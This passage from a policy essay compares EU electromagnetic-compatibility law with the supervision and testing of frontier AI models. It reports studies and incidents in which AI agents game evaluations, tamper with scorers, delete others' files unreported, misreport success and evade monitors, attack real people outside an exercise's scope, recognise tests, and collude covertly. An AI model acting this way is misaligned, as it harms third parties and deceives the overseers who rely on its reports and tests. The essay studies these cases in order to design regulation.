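Some of the same governments had backed firmer language seven weeks earlier. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), whose 22 signatories include the President of the European Commission, called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Leaders or ministers from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, and all five countries later signed the Paris text. Even the September call asks companies to include the testing in their own safety protocols and does not promise a law requiring it.

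Article 17 of the radio directive gives "where appropriate" a definite meaning by requiring assessment by an outside body where the maker has not fully applied a harmonised standard. If the signatories in Paris had adopted that test, every frontier model would have needed outside assessment, at least until a standard existed.

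## The case for continuing supervision

A developer can change what a frontier model does at any time after release. Supporters of continuing supervision therefore think oversight should focus on the model in use rather than on the decision to release it, whether the developer or an outside body makes that decision. EMC law already takes roughly this approach to one large class of equipment.

### Wind farms, factories and ice rinks

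A fixed installation is a combination of equipment assembled at a particular place for permanent use there. The European Commission's *Guide for the EMCD (Directive 2014/30/EU)* (2018) gives wind turbine stations, car plants, computer networks, airport luggage systems and ice rink machinery as examples. Fixed installations have to meet the same essential requirements on emissions and immunity as a product such as a lamp. But they carry no CE mark as a whole, and nobody has to sign a declaration or complete a formal assessment before switching one on. Owners can't get a certificate from a notified body even if they want one, because notified bodies have no role with fixed installations.

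Instead, Article 19 and Annex I of the 2014 directive set rules for building and running the installation. If a company builds a wind farm, for example, its engineers must follow good engineering practice and respect the component makers' information on intended use, such as instructions on earthing, filters or cable length. They must also document what they did. A responsible person, whom each member state identifies under its own rules, must keep the documents ready for inspection for as long as the wind farm operates, whereas a lamp maker has to keep its file for only ten years. If neighbours complain that the wind farm disrupts their radios, the authority can demand evidence of compliance and carry out an evaluation. If it finds that the wind farm doesn't comply, it must impose measures to correct this.

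In its guide, the European Commission accepts the suppliers' instructions as sufficient documentation for a solar installation made up entirely of CE-marked products. That seems a little lenient, since the Commission also warns in the guide that CE-marked products, such as a controller and a motor drive, can fail the requirements when combined.

Type testing, in which one sample stands for every unit made, does not suit most installations because they are the only one of their kind. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2002)759* (2002), which accompanied the proposal for the 2004 directive, adds that installations are large and complex, may be altered continuously, and have undefined and variable surroundings. It says a formal assessment could be "difficult or even impossible". The Commission also found it reassuring that authorities could order a troublesome installation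 to comply afterwards.

Delaney and van de Zande (2001), in *A Guide to the EU Directive on Electromagnetic Compatibility*, explain that even before the proposal, under the 1989 directive, a fixed installation needed no CE mark, declaration or competent body, and that authorities judged compliance case by case. Their simpler reason for the missing mark is that the installation isn't going to move around Europe.

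### A hosted model as an installation

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents. Customers send it requests and receive answers but never hold a copy of the model. The reasons the Commission gave in 2002 fit this kind of model well.

| | Fixed installation | Hosted frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| **Parts** | Standard equipment, and equipment built for the site | One or more models, filters, instructions, tools and computers |
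| **Changes** | Continuous alterations | Updates, new tools, more computing time for each answer |
| **Surroundings** | Undefined and variable | Millions of users, some of them hostile, and software the developer has never seen |
| **Who answers for it** | A responsible person under national rules | The developer |
| **Boundary** | Power, control and communication lines; radiation | The app and the programming interface, beyond which customers can attach tools of their own |
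| **Measurement** | Field strength, with few formal methods for a whole site | No generally accepted limit or unit |
| **Reach** | One site, with mostly local disturbance | Anywhere with an internet connection |
| **Remedy** | The operator brings it into compliance | The developer changes, restricts or withdraws it |

Even in measurement, EMC and frontier AI differ less than one would expect. Interference Technology's trade article *A change in international EMC legislation* names only one formal method for proving that an installation's radio emissions are too high.

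A hosted model can cause harm farther away than a fixed installation can. A wind farm stays in one place and its interference fades with distance, so the people affected live nearby and an engineer can find the source. A hosted model can help a user in one country break into a network in another, and the victim may never learn that a model was involved. EU law applies the lighter regime only to installations that stay in one place, and a mobile installation, such as a touring LED video wall, has to go through the ordinary procedure for apparatus. A model that a company offers across the Union is arguably more like the video wall than the wind farm.

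Waiting for complaints is also a much worse idea for AI, because a fault in a model might be discovered only after a successful attack on a hospital's network. So people who want continuing supervision of AI can't simply copy Article 19. They need a supervisor that looks for problems before anyone complains, and most of them use banking supervision as their example.

### Banks and drugs

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, compare banks with drug makers. A drug maker normally can't make a drug riskier once it is on the market, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. They think that frontier AI resembles the bank, and that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se".

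Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law apply to companies rather than to individual models, for example to companies that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. One reason is that the same model does better at many tasks when it has more computing time to work out an answer, so a developer can make it more capable without retraining it. Another is that models can be dangerous in combination. A company might own a highly capable model without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker one with it, and an assessor who examined them separately could reasonably pass both. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the requirements should be, so their argument is more useful for deciding what to supervise than how to supervise it.

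*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that researchers are investigating models that keep learning, so their weights change constantly. If a company offered such a model to the public, the version an assessor had approved would soon no longer exist.

Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* describes a supervisor that would have wide access to information, including internal documents, staff and meetings, and the discretion to act on what it found. It might begin with informal advice and go on to delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision.

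The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* builds on Wills and adds that each company should have its own team of supervisors. The team would normally start with the company's risk management and investigate further if something looked odd, for instance by trying to repeat a surprising evaluation. The essay also makes what may be the best argument against tying checks to release: the most serious future risks are likely to arise earlier, when a company uses its newest models internally for AI research. Such a model could escape, be stolen or corrupt its successors before anyone outside the company could assess it.

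### A safety case from claim to evidence

A supervisor also needs to know what the developer is relying on when it says a model is safe. Many researchers want developers to set this out in a safety case. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case must state its scope, meaning the conditions under which its argument holds, and not just that the developer followed a standard or ran good tests.

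*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to break a main claim into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. The template is for arguing that a model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattack. Few frontier developers could honestly argue that today, after incidents in which Anthropic's models gained access to real computer systems. The example below relies on safeguards instead, and its numbers are invented.

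The developer claims that an amateur criminal has less than a 5% chance of getting useful help from its hosted model with an attack on a hospital. The scope is the model as it runs today, in the public app, with file uploads switched off. The claim rests on three smaller ones:

- **The filter stops nearly all such requests.** Testers disguised 300 requests in different ways, and none got through. If the filter missed 1% of them, a run of 300 without a miss would have a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The developer therefore takes 1% as the upper limit.
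- **A criminal gets few attempts.** In a trial, the company's monitoring closed every test account by the fifth attempt. Five attempts at 1% each give a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%.
- **A criminal can't just open more accounts.** The company checks identities, and staff who tried to open second accounts failed.

The third claim is easy to overlook, but the whole case depends on it. Someone with twenty accounts would get a hundred attempts, and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 63%. A supervisor with little time should probably start there. (The arithmetic also assumes that criminals are no more inventive than the testers, which is a lot to assume.)

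Two months later, the developer lets users upload documents. The model hasn't changed, but the product is now outside the scope of the safety case, because nobody has tested whether the filter catches requests hidden in files. Testers try 300 such requests, and nine of them, or 3%, get through. A criminal who makes five attempts therefore has about a 14% chance of getting at least one through, which makes the safety case's main claim false. The developer can withdraw the uploads, improve the filter, or close accounts after a single attempt, which would bring the chance down to 3%. An assessor whose role ended with approving the model at release might never have heard about the change.

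A safety case can also fail when the developer has changed nothing. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) calls the work "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification". Somebody may discover a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), or the parts of an attack that don't involve AI may become easier. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases should cover a system's whole life, not mainly its deployment.

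Developers were slow to adopt safety cases. When *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* appeared in January 2025, no frontier company had published one for its AI. The paper proposed that developers build safety cases into their safety policies and use each to inform the other.

### Between the reviews

Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so the audits they propose would check some things more often than others. Auditors would periodically examine a company's governance and safety culture in depth, because these change slowly. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, such as the system's settings and its behaviour when customers' programs use it. Auditors would also carry out an extra review for a major change such as the upload button, if they knew about it.

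Supervision can be only partly automated. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that live data can produce more evidence than a safety case can incorporate, and that there are no common standards for revising the arguments automatically. Automated monitoring also needs data in a standard form, so it tends to miss the unexpected. Bank supervisors therefore also hold regular meetings, where, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, they ask questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

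Incident reports would alert regulators to problems with AI systems, much as neighbours' complaints do with wind farms. Neighbours have good reason to complain, but a developer would be reporting on itself, often as the only party with records of what happened. Regulators therefore need to back up reporting with inspections. The EU's 2026 amendments are a start, as they allow the AI Office to carry out remote or on-site inspections when it supervises AI systems (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

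### Would a supervisor ever say no?

By the time a supervisor finds a serious fault, millions of people and businesses may depend on the model. An EMC authority would be very unlikely to shut down a national power network because it silenced some radios. An AI supervisor could find it just as hard to withdraw a widely used model, with much more at stake.

Supervisors may also come to see things the company's way. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* concedes that this problem is worse under supervision than under more standardised regulation, because supervisors have wide discretion, work largely in confidence and can often expect a better-paid job at the company. Wills's remedies include moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining one they have supervised, and examining the same issue at several companies at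 once. The last remedy draws on criticism after the 2008 financial crisis that supervisors had studied individual banks closely but neglected the risks that arose between them.

There is some evidence that officials do block models. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, a government can block releases often, even without a formal licensing system. But blocking a new model is much easier than withdrawing one that people already rely on, and critics of supervisory discretion fear this use of unspecified criteria.

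A better answer is to change what happens when the supervisor does nothing. Under Article 19, a wind farm keeps running unless the authority acts. Legislators could instead make permission to run a model depend on an up-to-date safety case. If the upload button took the product outside the safety case's scope, the permission would lapse until the developer persuaded the supervisor to renew it. The developer would still have an incentive to write the scope as broadly as possible, so the supervisor would need to be strict about the scope at the start.

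### Published weights

All of this assumes that the developer still controls the model. If it publishes the weights, other people can run copies without filters or monitoring, and no supervisor can recall them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) identified the difficulty of stopping a model's capabilities from spreading as one of the main obstacles to regulating frontier AI. Release is therefore the decision that matters for these models, and even supporters of continuing supervision need a check before it.

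### Who would do the supervising

The history of EMC law suggests that legislators can't assume public authorities will develop expertise just because a law depends on it. In its 2002 memorandum, the European Commission explained that outside bodies could be optional because standards covered almost all equipment and makers already relied on them in 95% of cases. The directive itself doesn't give this reason. A study for the Commission predicted that makers would save money, while the authorities "would have to invest more in technical expertise". Some two decades later, stakeholders told the Commission that market surveillance was ineffective, though this doesn't prove that the authorities failed to invest.

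Continuous supervision of frontier AI companies would not need many people. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest banking groups, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*. The paper counts three to six US companies at the AI frontier, which would need 45 to 120 supervisors at the same rate. The AI Office's evaluation unit, with 36 people in July 2026, could assign six to twelve to each company if it did nothing else. Fees from the companies could pay for more staff, as they commonly do in finance. Recruitment is harder because the companies can offer far higher salaries, though Wills hopes that public service and real decision-making power will make up for some of the difference.

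Some people would rather rely on industry's expertise. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes existing government institutions as ill-equipped to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. It cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices US securities firms, as an example of regulation that keeps pace with an industry. A proposal in Lawfare would create a similar body for AI. Its rules would legally bind every frontier developer, and developers could appeal to a public agency and then to the federal courts. The proposal depends on careful design to stop the industry from capturing the body. The agency would also need enough experts of its own to recognise the body's mistakes.

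## Can tests show that a frontier model is safe enough to release?

A developer, an outside assessor and a supervisor would all have to rely on much the same tests. If those tests can't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, it matters less who runs them. EMC law can let manufacturers do so much of the assessment themselves partly because an emission test is unusually good evidence. AI evaluations have only some of the features that make emission tests good evidence.

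### What makes an emission test trustworthy

The mixer company measured a defined quantity, the field strength ten metres from the mixer, and compared it with a limit in a standard. It used a calibrated receiver and antenna, so another laboratory should get a similar reading, and it could state how far out that reading might be. The mixer also ran as it would at home, because a mixer can't tell a kitchen from a test site. (Some Volkswagen diesel cars could recognise an exhaust test, but only because engineers had programmed them to.)

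The reading can be several decibels away from the true value. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) gives benchmark uncertainties in its *Specification for radio disturbance and immunity measuring apparatus and methods* (2011), written by CISPR, its committee on radio interference. The benchmark is 6.3 dB for field strength between 30 MHz and 1 GHz, measured on an open site or in the usual kind of chamber, and 3.4 dB for disturbance on the mains lead between 150 kHz and 30 MHz. The true value should lie within these margins of the reading about 95% of the time. The IEC has amended the 2011 edition twice, most recently in *CISPR 16-4-2* (2018), so some current values may differ.

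An uncertainty of 6.3 dB is about a factor of two in field strength. The mixer's reading was 26 dBµV/m, so the true figure is probably between 19.7 and 32.3. The mixer passes because its reading is below the limit of 30, even though there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that its true emissions are above it.

The IEC handles this with a convention. If a laboratory's uncertainty is no greater than the benchmark, it compares the reading directly with the limit. Otherwise, it must first add the excess uncertainty to the reading. A laboratory with an uncertainty of 8.3 dB would add 2 dB, so the mixer would still pass at 28 dBµV/m. A slightly noisier mixer, with a reading of 29, would pass in a laboratory that meets the benchmark but fail in this one.

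Mass-produced goods get a further allowance, known as the 80%/80% rule. A test on a sample should give 80% confidence that at least 80% of the units comply. Seven mixers that all pass are about enough, because if a fifth of the company's mixers were over the limit, all seven would pass only 21% of the time (0.8⁷).

So even in EMC, a product can pass while many of its units exceed the limit. Regulators can accept this because a mixer slightly over the limit usually just makes a radio crackle.

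### Where passing an EMC test isn't enough

The IEC describes standard EMC tests as "simplified representations" of the interference that a product may meet in practice. It considers them meaningful if passing them correlates statistically with a high probability that the product will be compatible with its surroundings throughout its life. A high probability of compatibility is enough for a radio but not for a train's brakes.

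The second kind of problem concerns what engineers call functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly. The IEC's guidance on EMC and functional safety (IEC 61000-1-2) and a standard from the engineering association IEEE (IEEE 1848) both treat ordinary immunity tests as insufficient where interference could endanger life. An immunity test normally applies one disturbance at a time to a new, undamaged unit. In service, a unit may face a radio transmission and a power surge at the same time, after its filter's earth connection has been corroding for ten years. No practical test plan covers all such combinations.

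The acceptable failure rates are also too low to measure. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has four levels of strictness. For equipment in continuous use, the second strictest requires fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, which is over 1,100 years. Nobody can test one unit for that long, and testing a thousand units for a year would not provide enough evidence. Engineers therefore rely on the design as well. They might use two channels that work differently, so that one disturbance is unlikely to corrupt both in the same way, and have the system stop safely if the channels disagree. They still run the immunity tests, but the results are only part of the argument that the system is safe.

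Products that each comply can also cause interference together. Suppose four of the mixers run at the same distance from a radio. If their noise is unrelated, their powers add, and the total is 10 × log₁₀(4), or about 6 dB, higher than for one mixer. That makes 32 dBµV/m, above the limit that each mixer meets. Standards writers can allow for this, and CISPR has methods for deriving limits from statistics such as interference complaints. But a limit that suited homes with two such devices may be too lenient for homes with forty.

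### One model, three scores

AI evaluations produce numbers too, but those numbers depend heavily on what the tester counts as success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows this with questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

The Google researchers wrote 544 questions in 136 families, each with four versions of the same task that differ in names, layouts or details. They kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original question, and they chose questions that at least one AI model had got wrong. Then they gave each question to 18 models six times, without search or other tools.

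OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. With sixteen tries, four at each version, it scored 100% when only one answer had to be right and 92.4% when all sixteen did. Differences between models also grow when every answer must be right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all sixteen answers had to be right.

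Which of these scores matters for safety depends on what is being assessed. A criminal who wants a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software can ask sixteen times and needs only one good answer, so an assessor measuring dangerous capabilities should look at the highest score. For safeguards, which have to work every time, the assessor should look at the lowest. Even if all its figures were accurate, a developer that reported single-try results for both would understate the model's ability to do harm and the risk that its safeguards fail.

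The same study casts doubt on testing only the worst case. EMC law lets the mixer company test only the noisiest configuration, because an engineer can work out roughly which one that is. With the AI models, failure on one version of a question only weakly predicted failure on the other three. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models got it wrong in 78 of 108 tries, but made only 11 mistakes on the other three versions combined. The researchers had checked that all four versions followed the same logic, so there was no obvious reason to pick that one in advance as the worst case.

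(These aren't safety questions, and the researchers deliberately picked ones that models get wrong. The error rates therefore reveal little about how often models fail in ordinary use.)

### Counting cheats

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, comes closer to measuring a danger. One of its benchmarks records how often AI agents cheat. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Cheating here includes tampering with the program that scores the work, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

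*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark with 25 scenarios in 11 software environments. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't report it.

The score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. Of 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored lowest, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

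This is a defined quantity, and the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too big to be due to chance. Smaller differences are less certain. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the benchmark barely separates it from Gemini 4 Neon. A single cheat in five runs of one scenario would give a model a score of 0.8%. The range also covers only random variation within this set of tests. The 25 scenarios may be unlike the work that customers give the agent, which is probably the larger source of error.

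There is also no limit to compare the score with. Whether 4.1% is acceptable surely depends on what the agent does when it cheats, but counting runs gives a deleted file and a sabotaged safety check the same weight.

Calibration is another weak point. A laboratory can check its receiver against a signal of known strength, but people looking for cheating usually rely on another AI model to read the records. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, checked its monitor against cheating that staff had found by hand. It warns that the monitor may still miss some cases, so its cheating rates are lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm the cheats its tool found, but it can't rule out others the tool missed. It presents its figures as what the current tool detected, not as "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

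Such tools may miss a lot of cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, notes that NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the records from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. His own company, Dreadnode, gave 23 hacking tasks to 22 models and audited every record. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successful attempts involved cheating. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of all records, the second is a share of successes, and the models differed. Even so, it is hard to imagine the results of two competent EMC laboratories differing by a factor of about 100.

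### How hard did the tester try?

Nobody knows for certain when a test has drawn out everything a model can do, whereas an EMC engineer testing a mixer knows when it is at full speed.

Kelly and colleagues varied one setting, how much a model reasons before it answers. Gemini 3.6 Flash got all sixteen answers right in 8.0% of families with reasoning off and in 44.7% with it set to high. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at maximum, while Gemini 4 Neon gained only about one point. Effort made the most difference in mathematics and procedures, where Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55.1% at low effort and 97.5% at high. On vision tasks, it gained only about three points.

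An assessor who tested a model for help with cyberattacks at the wrong setting could therefore miss much of its ability. Even if the setting mattered little for a similar model, it might matter more for this one. Changing the setting is the simplest adjustment and takes seconds, but a determined attacker might work for months to give the model better tools, worked examples or a team of other agents.

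Test results can also make a model look more capable than it is. In the Dreadnode study, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions, and others had read the answers from the testing system's own files. If the danger in question is the ability to break into an unfamiliar network, the honest figure is nearer the mark. (A model that can get into the testing system is showing a worrying ability of another kind.)

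Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. With the strictest wording, which listed the forbidden behaviour and said that cheating would count as failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more, and some of the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test equipment. A result therefore means little unless the tester publishes the instructions, the settings and the number of attempts, just as an EMC standard specifies the distance and the type of antenna.

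### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Many researchers worry about this problem most, and good instruments and careful settings would not solve it.

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet, which the exercise did not permit. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these came from nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI reports no real-world harm.

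In its written reasoning, the model had called the people it was targeting simulated "personas", so it may have attacked because it mistook a real person for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation by replaying the incident offline, as described in the institute's full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to add more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise.

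After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task instead, it attacked every time, even after sixteen edits. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An assessor who relied on the model's answers about right and wrong would have misjudged how it would behave.

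The researchers then built 100 simulated hacking exercises and tested eight models on them. Each exercise had a permitted target and a way to attack an outsider instead. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
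| **Claude Mythos 5** | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Claude Mythos 5.1** | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0% | Practical obstacles |

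GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same score, but treating them as equally safe would be a mistake. When GPT-5.5 didn't attack, it was usually because of an obstacle, such as an account it couldn't create, so it might well attack where the obstacle is missing.

The newer Claude models' low scores may reflect progress, but these models also considered far more often that they might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether they would act as intended. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. Models that recognise such a test generally don't attack, so Järviniemi and colleagues don't attribute the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic disagrees with the institute about the cause, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations predict the same scores, so the published test results can't settle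 the disagreement.

Recognition can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. A model that treats everything around it as fake might attack more freely than it would on the real internet, so the 32% figure could be too high. UK AISI advises treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That is sensible, because Mythos 5 attacked a real person on the basis that the person was simulated. At present, a bad test result is therefore a much stronger reason to hold a model back than a good result is to release it.

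### A thousand runs without a failure

Suppose researchers solved all of these problems, and a developer ran a perfectly realistic test 1,000 times without the model ever recognising it as a test or failing it. How safe would the model be?

The 95% upper bound comes from the same sum as the filter test in the hospital safety case. If the runs are independent, it is the failure rate *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

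(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

The developer can therefore claim a failure rate of no more than about 0.3%. That limit is excellent if a failure is a spelling mistake, but useless if it is step-by-step help with a pathogen. A popular model might handle 100 million similar requests, which would allow up to about 300,000 failures. The true number could be zero, but the test can't show that. The developer would need about 300 million runs without a failure to lower the limit to one failure in 100 million requests.

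Real benchmarks are often smaller. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 14 of the 18 models got at least one right answer in each of the 136 families, but the range Kelly and colleagues give for this perfect score extends down to 97.3%.

The runs must also be independent. A developer could reach 1,000 runs by repeating 25 scenarios 40 times each, but if the model's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, the repetitions add very little and the developer effectively has 25 results. The upper bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11%.

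Most importantly, the runs must resemble real use. Serious failures can be rare and peculiar. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of tests in which the company believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. The search found three cases where a model had broken into somebody else's system, or one in 47,000. At that rate, a test with 1,000 runs would have about a 2% chance of showing at least one.

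Anthropic then found a fourth case in records it had overlooked. It widened the search to roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan, and found nothing else as serious. All four cases came from exercises built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly connected them to the internet while telling the model there was no connection. A correctly configured exercise would not have produced a break-in of this kind, even in another billion runs.

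### Agents that copy each other

Agents also stop being independent once they can see one another's work, which is the closest AI equivalent to the problem of the four mixers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it.

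Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's attempt to cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new problems. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The same thing can happen outside an experiment. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that OpenAI's agents communicated and collaborated before they attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Faisal says that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them.

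An engineer can calculate in advance that four mixers will produce 6 dB more interference than one. No such formula exists for agents, so a developer that tests one agent at a time and measures a cheating rate of 2% has learned little about what happens when a customer runs 256 of them together.

### Risks that tests can put a bound on now

Someone who favours testing could reply that the same argument would count against EMC tests, which are also imperfect but which nobody proposes to give up. Today's tests can be informative about some AI risks, either because the risks occur often enough to show up in testing or because they require abilities that the models are far from having.

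Tests are most clearly useful for common failures. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding agent sessions. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it evaded monitoring, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved its work. With so many sessions, the sampling error is only about 0.3 percentage points either way. The classifier's errors may be larger, but a developer could still tell whether the rate was nearer 2% or 20%. An authority could set a limit for failures like these today.

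Tests can also show how well a model's safeguards withstand known attacks. Gray Swan measures the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The figures are 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. An assessor can reject a model on such numbers, but approving one is harder because an attacker can keep trying. At 2.9% per attempt, ten independent attempts have about a 25% chance of at least one success.

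Some people are much better than others at breaking models. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts worked. Only 1,179 participants had any success. Many of the rest probably gave up early, but a skilled minority clearly did better than the average. A test like this can therefore put a rough bound on what an amateur using other people's tricks will manage, but not on what a talented attacker who invents new ones will.

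Tests are most likely to show that a model is safe enough when it is plainly too weak to cause the danger in question. If a model can't complete an essential step of a task even when experts do everything they can to help it, the developer doesn't need to show that it fails 99.9999% of the time. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of misbehaviour by AI agents, reasons this way about rogue deployments, in which an agent would run outside its developer's control. It concludes that making such a deployment robust against a determined effort to shut it down "appears well beyond the agents' observed capabilities". It also reports that none of the agents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its records.

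That catalogue predates the break-ins of July 2026. Arguments from inability can be very strong, but they hold only until models improve. They also assume that the model is trying. A model that recognised a test of dangerous abilities might do badly on purpose, and its results would look the same as if it lacked those abilities.

That leaves rare failures, attacks by skilled people, and loss of control over a model that behaves well under test. These are among the main reasons people want frontier models assessed. Tests before release have already missed some of these problems. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a new 24-hour review before using it widely as an agent inside the company. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use.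 The institute still considers tests before release necessary, but thinks control should centre on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

Backup safeguards also need to be described carefully. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the same model, Anthropic clarified that it had tried to defeat only one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system.

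### What would settle the question

EMC limits deserve trust because people have compared them with what happens in homes. A similar comparison is possible for AI, at least for common failures. Before release, a developer could publish a predicted failure rate, such as that its agent will misreport its success in 1% of coding sessions. Somebody could then measure the rate in real sessions, as Zhang did. If the predictions for several models in a row were right to within a factor of two, the tests would be about as accurate as a measurement of radiated emissions, and it would be hard to argue that AI is too different to be covered by a standard. If the predictions were regularly wrong by a factor of ten, a standard based on them would mislead people.

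Experiments could also address disagreements about effort. Several teams could test the same model without seeing each other's results. It would be better if the developer had secretly trained an unusual ability into the model, since the results would then show which teams found it and how long they took. EMC laboratories learn about their own errors in a similar way, by taking turns measuring the same device.

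Researchers could use a different experiment to check whether a model recognises tests, mixing tests with records of real use and asking the model to tell them apart. If it did no better than chance, its good behaviour in the tests would be much stronger evidence of how it behaves in real use, and Anthropic and UK AISI would have a way to resolve their disagreement about the newer Claude models. This would only work with a model that answers such questions honestly, and Mythos 5's answers were a poor guide to its actions. UK AISI is already trying to make its simulations more realistic, having left GPT-6 Astra out of some experiments because the model recognised them as tests too often.

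If a failure must not happen even once in 100 million uses, perfect results in all of these experiments would not be enough, because nobody is going to complete the 300 million realistic runs needed before each release. A developer would have to argue, as railway engineers do, that the failure could happen only if several different safeguards failed together. Tests could then check each safeguard separately, at failure rates that a few thousand runs can measure. The argument would still depend on the safeguards failing independently, and there is good reason to doubt that they would if the model can look for a way past all of them at once.

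## Is the maker's assessment or a paid outsider's more reliable?

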